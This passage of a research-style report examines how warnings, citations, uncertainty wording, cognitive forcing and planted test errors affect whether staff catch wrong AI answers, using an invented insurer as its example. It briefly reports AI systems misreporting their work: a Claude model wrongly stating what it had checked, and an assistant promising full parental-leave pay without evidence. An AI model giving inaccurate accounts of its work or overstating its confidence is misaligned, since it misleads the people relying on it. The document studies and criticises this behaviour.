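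Wadhwa and colleagues, working with health workers, measured the gap between the share of right answers people follow and the share of wrong answers they follow. This gap shows whether an interface change helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them more reluctant to follow any. Suppose a new screen lowers the share of right answers followed from 90% to 70%, and of wrong answers from 60% to 40%. The gap stays at 30 points, so people have become more reluctant but no better at telling right from wrong. If the shares fall to 85% and 30% instead, the gap widens to 55 points, so people have become better at telling them apart.

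Even if a new screen widens the gap between how often staff accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, it may not be worth its cost, because right answers usually far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the screen lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 60%. That stops 8 errors. If it also lowers acceptance of right answers from 95% to 90%, staff reject 48 more right answers. If each error costs $1,000 and replacing a rejected answer costs $15, the company saves $8,000 and spends $720 on the extra rejections. If each error costs $50, the company saves only $400 for the same $720 and would do better to keep the old screen.

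### Warnings and highlighted words

A fixed warning is the easiest change to make. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomized trial of one with 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three written cases and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for a different diagnosis. One group also saw a prominent warning that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

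The title overstates what the trial can show. Every case fitted both diagnoses, so the feedback was not clearly wrong, and the trial could not measure whether the warning helped students reject errors. Students also followed the advice so rarely that a warning could not reduce this much further. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, where 1 means no effect, so a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059), so the warning may have made a few of them think harder.

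In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) used advice that was clearly right or wrong. They recruited 400 people online to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted in pink or red, and a fourth saw an argument or calculation that left out the answer.

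The table shows how often people adopted the advice on the logic questions when their first answer had differed from it.

| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

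Highlighting mostly lowered acceptance of all advice, right or wrong. The reminder did best, and was the only version that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, compared with plain advice (p = 0.04). But Bo and colleagues compared this ratio 12 times across the two tasks, so one result of that strength could easily be due to chance. On the bean jars, no version improved the ratio significantly. Leaving the answer unstated also mainly reduced people's use of advice in general, making them less likely to move at all towards both helpful advice (67%, down from 91%) and unhelpful advice (57%, down from 85%).

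The reminder added almost no time. Highlighting took people longer, and when the answer was left unstated, they spent nearly twice as long on advice about the jars as on their first attempt. People found all three versions less helpful than plain advice. Highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate and left people less confident.

Highlighting can also mislead because it marks words the model predicted with low confidence, which may not be the wrong ones. A model might give "keep" and "retain" similar probabilities but give the incorrect "five years" a high probability. The highlighting would then draw the employee's attention to the verb and away from the error. However, Bo and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting reduced overreliance when people searched for information, and a classroom study in which a reminder reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance.

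None of this shows that a warning makes people look anything up. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so people who took the reminder seriously could only think again. They also warn that a fixed reminder may lose its effect as users get used to it. An employee might see the same one several thousand times a year.

### Explanations and links to sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 US adults answered eight factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three source links, both, or neither.

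| What came with the answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The first gap is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. The increase was larger for right answers, but not significantly so. Sources made people follow right answers more and wrong answers less, which is what a good design should do. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction for wrong answers.

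An explanation can still help people notice an error if it contradicts itself. One explanation placed more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People followed 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. But wrong answers don't always come with contradictory explanations, so a company can't rely on them to reveal errors.

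Participants shown links to sources spent about 11 seconds longer per question when Theta was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links but did not click and 19.5% for those who had no links. Opening a source was associated with spending about an extra minute per question. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may reflect who they were. Nearly two-thirds of those who clicked still gave Theta's wrong answer.

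Citations can raise trust in a chatbot's replies even when few people check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each reply. Replies came with zero, one or five citations. People trusted replies with citations more, even when the software had taken the citations at random from other participants' questions, so the mere presence of a citation can raise trust. Relevant citations raised trust further, but five raised it no more than one did. People checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 replies that had any (9.8%), and hovering over the citation number to see the web address counted as a check. Those who checked tended to trust the reply less, perhaps because they already doubted it. The study measured trust, not whether people acted on errors.

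People look at evidence far more often when it is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two short evidence documents for each that opened in the same window. Sixty-four per cent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

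Everyone in this experiment had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much of that gap the evidence produced. Participants also only had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research, which made it easier to resist an error than if they had needed to find the right answer. The explanations also reduced checking. Without one, 83% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations.

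### When the cited text misleads

Chanda and colleagues went further and made sure people read the cited text. Their participants were 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after training. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer chosen by CORA, an AI assistant that retrieves passages from guidelines and a textbook. The passages appeared beside the answer, with the relevant sentences highlighted. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

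Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

The cited passages seem to have influenced which answers physicians changed. When physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, they adopted CORA's answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) if they thought at least one passage supported it, and in 17 of 50 (34%) if they thought none did. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases (35%) if they thought a passage supported CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 (92%) if they thought none did. By the gap test, physicians were worse at telling right advice from wrong when a passage seemed to support it (a gap of 12 points) than when none did (26 points).

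It was still usually sensible for physicians to switch to CORA's answer. Among the cases with apparent support where only one of them was right at first, CORA was right in 121 and the physician in 23. Switching every time would have given physicians 121 right answers, compared with the 101 they ended up with. But the 23 cases where CORA was wrong looked much like the 121 where it was right, and a gain in average accuracy does little to make up for a missed melanoma.

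The fall from 92% to 35% is also uncertain. The second figure is based on 23 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues did not control which passages seemed supportive, and they collected the ratings after showing CORA's answer. A physician partly persuaded by the answer may have judged the passage more supportive. The study also had no group that saw the answers without citations, or that only reconsidered the questions, so it cannot show how much of the overall gain came from the citations.

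The difference between these results and the Theta experiment probably depends more on what the cited passages contained than on whether people opened them. People trusting citations without opening them would fit the result with random citations, but not the result with physicians, who had the text in front of them and had to rate it. The links attached to Theta's answers led to mostly accurate pages, so anyone who read one carefully could find the fact that contradicted a wrong answer. CORA based its answers on the passages it cited, so if it misread a passage or retrieved one that was merely on the same topic, the passage could easily look like support.

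The insurer's assistant could fail in the same way. If it takes "five years" from the clause on sales calls, a link to that clause will show the employee the words "five years" in a real company policy. Opening the link helps only if the employee notices that the clause is about something else. The screen should show the clause's heading and scope as well as the matching sentence. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that indicate whether a source proves an answer or only matches its subject, but they did not test one.

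### Telling people where the system fails

A company that has audited its assistant can tell staff which kinds of question it gets wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) describes a test of this approach from before chatbots were common in offices. The 225 participants sorted real hotel reviews from fake ones, labelled satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some had suggestions from a simulated AI, and some also saw notes on the kinds of item it often got wrong. For example, a participant might read that the AI was only 20% accurate for reviews of that type.

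On the reviews and the birds, people who had the AI with notes were significantly more accurate than people without AI, but not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without notes. Accuracy did not improve overall on the satellite images, which people labelled correctly about 90% of the time without help. The evidence is therefore weaker than the review by Blanchard and colleagues suggests in crediting such descriptions with better reliance "across three domains".

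A note is more likely to improve accuracy on the items it describes when people can judge those items themselves. The AI was usually wrong about two similar species of woodpecker, and its suggestions made people less accurate than they were alone. The notes removed that harm because people could look at the bird and decide for themselves. With fake reviews, the notes did not significantly improve accuracy on the items they described, probably because people who knew the AI was likely to be wrong still couldn't tell which reviews were fake. Most of the gain came from reviews without a note, where people followed the AI more.

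That second effect is useful if the company has found all of the assistant's weak spots, but otherwise staff may take the absence of a note as reassurance. The notes did not change how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. Cabrera and colleagues could not determine how much time the notes added because participants often took breaks.

For the insurer, the warning "often wrong about when a retention period starts" is more useful than "may contain errors", as long as the employee can open the clause that specifies when the period starts.

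### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a screen so that people have to think before they can take the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of doing this. People had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or make their own decision first, which they could revise after seeing it. The 199 participants in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. The simulated AI was right on three-quarters of the questions.

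When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if its suggestion and explanation appeared at once, and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases without cognitive forcing and 27% with it. People with no AI found it in 49%, so cognitive forcing removed only part of the harm.

Overall accuracy hardly changed (57% with cognitive forcing, 56% without). Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right, and the averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to about 67%. Cognitive forcing still widened the gap, but because the AI was right three times out of four, the losses cancelled most of the gains. With an assistant that is right 96% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy, and would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer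 did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

People rated the system as more complex with cognitive forcing (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also rated it slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use it, but those differences could be due to chance. People who enjoy demanding thinking made significantly more fully correct decisions with cognitive forcing when the AI was wrong, while the gain for others was small and not significant. The three versions of it did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that deciding first works better than waiting.

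Later experiments give little reason to expect that having people decide before they see advice will solve the problem. Bo and colleagues made every participant answer first, and those who then saw plain advice still followed it 56% of the time when it was wrong and differed from their own answer. The physicians who used CORA had also committed to an answer first. Neither study had a group that skipped this step, so they don't show how much worse people would have done without it.

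An employee who asks about a retention period may have no answer of their own to give first. The insurer could instead show the policy, ask the employee to find the period, and then reveal the assistant's answer. That would take nearly as long as doing without the assistant, so the insurer should reserve it for decisions where a mistake is expensive.

### Labels that record a check

Someone else can also check the output in advance and tell staff it has been checked. In the university course described in *Verified, not generated*, a named teaching assistant checked AI-written podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides before students saw them. The assistant compared definitions with the lecture slides and made sure the source documents justified the quiz answers. The first drafts needed corrections before release. Producing and checking a week's materials took about 30 minutes,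 or 2.5 hours over the five weeks for a class of 85.

The 36 students who gave feedback reacted to the label in different ways. One was glad to concentrate on understanding "rather than fact-checking", while another said the label "made me more critical, not less" because it freed attention for deeper questions. The students' exam results were better than the previous year's pattern would predict. But nobody received the same materials unchecked, so those results can't show what the checking or the label contributed.

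A label can stay on an answer after the check behind it is out of date. The paper's remedy is to record what someone checked, who checked it and when. The date also matters because a model update can change the kind of mistakes the checker needs to look for. At the insurer, such a record might read: "Compared with section 4 of the records policy, version of 1 March 2026, by the records officer on 3 November 2026." Software could remove the label whenever the policy, the model or the answer's wording changed.

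This works only for text that stays the same. An assistant that writes a new answer for every employee would need a new check each time. The insurer could store checked answers to its most common questions and show those instead. If 200 employees read a stored answer, a $15 check costs 7.5 cents per reader. Assuming that an error would cost $1,000 for each reader and that the check catches three in four errors, the check pays for itself if the answer has more than a 0.01% chance of containing such an error.

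### Planted test errors

Airport security uses test images to keep screeners alert when real threats are rare. While a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon. The screener then learns it was a test, whether or not they caught it. Supervisors also learn how many test items each screener catches.

An office version would occasionally show staff a deliberately wrong answer and reveal the test before anyone acted on it. This might help the new employee in the earlier example, who stopped checking after nine checks found no errors. Planted errors don't show how often the assistant itself is wrong, so they would have to give the employee another reason to check. This is plausible because holding people accountable for accuracy reduced errors in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick.

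Planted errors would also help the insurer estimate how many real errors get past its staff. Suppose it plants 40 wrong answers, and staff catch 24 of them (60%) along with 12 real errors. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, and about 8 got through. The estimate is rough, because with only 40 planted errors the true catch rate could be from about 45% to 74%. But if the assistant is wrong 4% of the time, an audit would have to check about 500 answers to find 20 real errors.

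Researchers often plant errors in AI output to see what people do, including in several experiments reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues. None of the 18 studies in their table tested whether planting errors regularly keeps people checking. Companies or researchers may have tried this elsewhere.

Planting errors to test staff has risks. If the planted errors are clumsier than the assistant's own, staff will learn to spot the tests but catch few real mistakes. They may also start rejecting correct answers or resent a tool that deliberately misleads them. The insurer should tell staff that tests exist, keep planted errors out of customer letters and live records, and count the correct answers staff reject as well as the errors they miss.

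### An answer screen for the insurer

The table shows what a better screen might add to the assistant's "five years". All the details on it are invented.

| Part of the screen | What the employee sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approved for use | "Privacy and security review passed, January 2026" | No known test of separating this from accuracy |
| Checked for accuracy | "Nobody has checked this answer", or a record of the check | Students valued a named checker; effect on catching errors untested |
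| Model and source date | The model's name and version, and "Records policy, in force since 1 March 2026" | No known test of whether this changes checking |
| The policy clause | The clause next to the answer, with its heading and scope | Most people open evidence on the same screen; showing the scope is untested |
| Known weak spot | "Wrong in 12 of 100 audited answers about when a period starts" | Mixed results with reviews, satellite images and birds; untested with office assistants |
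| Required check | Appears only before costly actions | Cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice; triggering it by risk is untested |

The first two lines separate approval from accuracy, so that employees don't mistake a privacy review for a test of the answers. "Nobody has checked this answer" differs from a general warning because it disappears once someone checks the answer. The source date lets employees notice when the assistant is using last year's policy. The model's name will mean little to most staff, but anyone investigating an error can use it to find out which system produced the error and whether an earlier audit still applies.

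The required check should depend on what the employee is about to do. Suppose the assistant is wrong about retention periods 1% of the time, and the employee needs the figure only for an internal note, where an error would cost $1,000. The expected loss is $10. By the earlier rule, a $15 check that catches three in four errors is worthwhile only when the expected loss exceeds $20, so the interface should not require it here. A $1 glance at the clause on the screen would still be worthwhile.

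If deleting the complaint file too early could cost $20,000, the expected loss is $200. When the employee tries to delete it, the records system could ask them to select the policy sentence that states the retention period for complaints. If that sentence gives seven years, the software can detect the conflict with the assistant's answer of five years and stop the deletion. This is better than a box marked "I have checked this", which anyone can tick without looking. The check could still fail if the employee selects the clause on sales calls, so the software should show the clause's heading again before deleting the file.

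The insurer should test the whole screen before giving it to all staff, because the parts may interfere with each other, as explanations and sources did in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. It could run a practice exercise in which employees are randomly assigned to the new screen or the old one, half to each, and both groups see the same right and wrong answers. It would need to record how many right and wrong answers staff accept, whether they open the policy and how long they take. A follow-up a few months later would show whether people still read the labels once the screen is familiar.

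## What the model itself can say and do

People often copy a model's answer out of the screen where it first appeared. If the insurer's employee pastes "five years" into an email, the email won't include the clause or the record of checks, but it may include anything else the model wrote in the answer. The answer can include the model's confidence in a particular claim, separate the policy's words from the model's inference, and list what the model did not check. It can also be labeled a draft and name someone who can confirm it. The model can also request approval before it posts anything. Researchers have tested how people respond to expressed uncertainty far more than they have tested these other measures.

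### How much the wording matters

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people chose between relying on an AI's answer and looking it up themselves. Only 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses to each phrase, so chance could easily explain the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the difference between 4% and 92%.

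*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways for an AI to express doubt. In the experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, and most of these people had help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine used first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but..."), people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Accuracy seemed to improve because people followed fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had effects in the same direction, but weaker and not statistically significant. That alone does not prove that the first-person wording is better. If it is, one possible reason is that "it's not clear" can sound as if nobody knows the answer, while "I'm not sure" suggests that another source might.

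The assistant's wording affects people whether or not it is justified. If the assistant writes that it is completely sure the answer is five years, few employees will open the policy to check it.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

A model's stated doubt is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied whether models have information about which of their answers are likely to be wrong, and whether that information reaches the reader. They measured a model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, or to the word "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. They then showed 301 participants answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, without those probabilities,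 and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

The researchers scored both the models and the people using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that their explanations did not convey.

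In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident when the wording was more confident. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy. But no participant used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence, so the experiment cannot show whether people would learn to trust such wording or stop noticing it.

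Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgement, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. The same doubt could be more useful in an office, where an employee who doubts the five-year figure can open the records policy.

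It is also hard to get an accurate measure of a model's confidence. An organization may be unable to see the model's internal probabilities, and asking the model how confident it is tends to give a figure less accurate than those probabilities. In Ahuja's tests, stated confidence was almost useless on summaries of real filings.

### Why a hedge on every answer tells the reader nothing

Many assistants end every answer with a phrase such as "please verify this information". The phrase may remind people to be careful, but it cannot tell them which answers need a check. The odds that an answer is wrong, once the reader has seen the phrase, are

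**odds before × (share of wrong answers with the phrase ÷ share of right answers with the phrase)**

If every answer includes "please verify", the phrase appears in 100% of wrong answers and 100% of right ones, so it does not change the odds that an answer is wrong. In the earlier example, 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong, so an answer with the phrase has a 4% chance of being wrong. An employee who knew the assistant's error rate would already have known that.

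Now suppose the phrase appears on 30 of the 40 wrong answers and on 96 of the 960 right ones. An answer with the phrase is wrong 24% of the time, and an answer without it only 1.1% of the time, which is below the 2% threshold for a $15 check. Staff could check only the 126 marked answers for $1,890 and catch 22 or 23 errors. Checking everything would catch 30 but cost $15,000, so at $1,000 per error, checking only the marked answers leaves the company about $5,600 better off.

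The phrase helps this much only if it is quite selective. If it appeared on 20 of the wrong answers and 144 of the right ones, 2.4% of the unmarked answers would be wrong, and staff should still check all of those. A model with an AUC of 0.77 could be roughly this selective, assuming its confidence scores follow normal distributions. The models Steyvers and colleagues tested were at about that level, but on questions much harder for them than routine office questions would be.

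### Some models guess far more than others

A model can also decline to answer, and models differ widely in how often they do so instead of giving a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, it calculates the share that the model answered wrongly rather than declined. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

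The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. A model with a 59% rate that answers 70% of questions correctly gives a wrong answer to about 18% of all questions and declines to answer about 12%. The October post has enough figures to calculate these shares for three models. Claude's accuracy is an estimate from its overall score, which appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

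| Model | Right, of all questions | Guessing rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of the answers it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 21% |

Claude gave more correct answers than Argon, but it was also wrong much more often when it answered. The last column is the relevant one for an employee who gets an answer, and an employee who gets none has to look up the information anyway. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one.

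These questions are a poor guide to how often a company assistant is wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, says it measures what a model can recall without search tools or supplied documents. An assistant that has been given the records policy does not need to recall the retention period. The rates are more relevant when the search finds nothing, because a model that tends to guess may then invent a plausible company rule. But guessing about general facts may not predict guessing about an unclear clause, so the insurer should test the assistant on questions its documents do not answer.

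That test should also count needless refusals. *Know2Guess* (2026) gave small open-weights models some questions they should answer and others they should decline. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined. Qwen3-8B declined all of them, but also declined 36% of the questions it should have answered. The newer Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the questions it should have declined and only 6% of those it should have answered, so a model can avoid most guessing without refusing many questions it should answer.

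The organization can change this behaviour without changing the model. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test on older models in which an instruction to abstain was enough to stop GPT-4o from answering when it lacked the evidence. With that instruction, GPT-4o also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered. The German university's chatbot had no such instruction.

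### A leave answer in the company's voice

An employee joined the insurer on 1 September 2026, on a contract that ends on 30 June 2027. A baby is due on 10 May, and the employee gives the company assistant these dates and asks about paid parental leave. The assistant replies:

> We offer 12 weeks' paid parental leave to employees with 26 weeks' service. You joined us in September, so you will qualify by May, and we will pay you for the full 12 weeks.

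The opening sentence paraphrases the policy, the statement about qualifying is an inference from the dates, and the promise of full pay is a guess. "We" makes all three sound like the company's decision. The policy, invented for this example, does not mention fixed-term contracts, and this one ends about five weeks before the leave would. The same model could have written:

> According to section 7 of the leave policy, in force since 1 January 2026, "Employees with 26 weeks' continuous service on the due date may take 12 weeks' paid parental leave." I infer that you should meet that condition, because you will have about 36 weeks' service on 10 May. But you said your contract ends on 30 June, about seven weeks after the due date, and section 7 does not mention fixed-term contracts. I have not seen your contract or checked the law, so I don't know whether the company would pay you for the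 other five weeks. This is a draft answer, not a decision by the company. The HR leave team can confirm it.

Separating the quotation from the inference shows the employee how to check each part. The employee can check the quotation with a glance at section 7, but for the inference, someone needs to confirm that 36 weeks is right and that no other condition applies. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list tested this separation. It is likely to fail when the model puts its own words in quotation marks. Text matching can catch that error, but not a real quotation taken from the wrong section.

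The statement about what the model has not seen directs the employee to the contract, the document most likely to change the answer. There is some evidence that such statements work. Blanchard and colleagues count explicit statements that no source data exist among the cues that have changed people's behaviour, although they doubt that an organization's assistant would volunteer them. A model can also be wrong about what it has checked, as a Claude model was about the diaphragm. A list of opened files, added by software, would be more reliable than the model's own account.

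Calling the answer a draft prevents the employee from mistaking it for a promise. Kim and colleagues compared "I" with impersonal wording, not with "we", so their experiment does not show how an institutional voice affects checking. "We are not sure" might even suggest that HR has considered the case and not decided. The draft label can also be lost when someone copies the answer, just as the note on the company wiki was lost when an editor deleted it. The label would not necessarily protect the insurer from a claim like the one against Air Canada.

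Staff can resolve doubts more easily when the model names someone who can confirm its answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' factual knowledge, recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that declines to answer tells people where to find reliable information. GPT-5 mini and two other models in that test declined roughly half of the questions or more, so they would have had many occasions to do this. The recommendation is a proposal, not a finding about users. In an office, the model might name a team that no longer exists, so the contact should come from a maintained directory. The model might also refer so many people to HR that it saves no time.

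### Asking before posting

An agent's mistake on a shared channel can mislead everyone who reads it, not just the person who asked. Before posting, the agent could therefore show that person the exact text, name the channel and wait for approval. At Meta, this would have given the engineer a chance to test the agent's advice before colleagues saw it.

Requests for approval lose their value if they come too often. An employee who approves 50 harmless calendar changes a week may approve a bad post to 3,000 colleagues just as quickly. The agent should ask about actions that reach other people or are hard to undo, and the software should block those actions until someone approves them.

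### What the developers' published rules cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI reorganized its document, the Model Spec, around five values on 29 October 2026, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can direct how their applications behave, within limits the company sets.

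*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under the new version, a model should check with a person if it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection, and should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task. But OpenAI moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from its highest level of authority to one that users can override. An employee could then tell an assistant to stop asking before each post, and only the employer's software could prevent this.

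OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since superseded, encouraged administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow OpenAI's transparency principles but did not require them to. An employer therefore had a good deal of freedom in how its assistant presented itself.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do. It also asks Claude to be calibrated, which includes not conveying more confidence than it has, even when that puts it at odds with an official body. A business can give Claude another name and personality, but cannot have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks or deceive users in ways that harm them. Anthropic also says that relying on a source that is hard to check is healthy only if the source is reliable and the trust depends on that reliability.

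These principles rule out the promise of full pay in the leave answer, because the model had no evidence for it. They do less to address borrowed authority. "We offer 12 weeks' paid parental leave" is true, and a company may legitimately have its assistant say "we". Even if a model stated each claim with exactly the confidence it deserves, readers might believe the claims more than they should because of the company logo above them. Anthropic's principle about healthy trust comes closest to addressing this problem, but the constitution does not apply it to an employer's name. OpenAI's document values truthfulness about what a model knows, but that does not settle how a model should respond to trust it did nothing to earn.

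Publishing a rule also does not ensure that a model follows it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's own tests against an earlier version of the Spec, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. These scores cover many kinds of behaviour, so they do not show how often a model overstates its confidence in a company rule.

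### Whether the extra words are worth it

The rewritten leave answer has 114 words and the original has 34. The extra words take about 20 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, which is reasonable when five weeks' pay is at stake but a nuisance when an employee asks where to park. The assistant could keep answers short when a quotation settles the question, and add an inference or say what it doesn't know only when that could change what the employee does.

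Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a statement of confidence. An assistant that surrounds one important unknown with three paragraphs of reasoning could therefore leave the employee more confident than if it had just said "I am not sure."

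Employees may also ignore the markers. Participants in these experiments noticed expressions of doubt, but those in Steyvers and colleagues' study were asked to judge whether each answer was right, while someone filling in a leave form is trying to finish it. Markers may hold people's attention longer if they are rare and specific, but that needs testing over several months of ordinary work. The insurer could record how often staff open the policy after an answer marked "not settled" and after one with no marker. If the two rates become the same, the markers are no longer prompting extra checks.

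When an assistant is open about the limits of its answer, people might trust the answer too much. An employee who reads "I have not checked the law" may infer that the assistant checked everything else. In the study by Ding and colleagues, even random citations raised trust, so an answer can gain trust by looking careful when it is not. An honest admission about an unimportant detail could have the same effect.

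The insurer could test this by showing staff three versions of the same wrong answer: one that marks the wrong claim as uncertain, one that marks a harmless detail as uncertain, and one that marks nothing. If staff accept the error more often when the harmless detail is marked than when nothing is, the model's candour about the detail is increasing their trust in the wrong claim.
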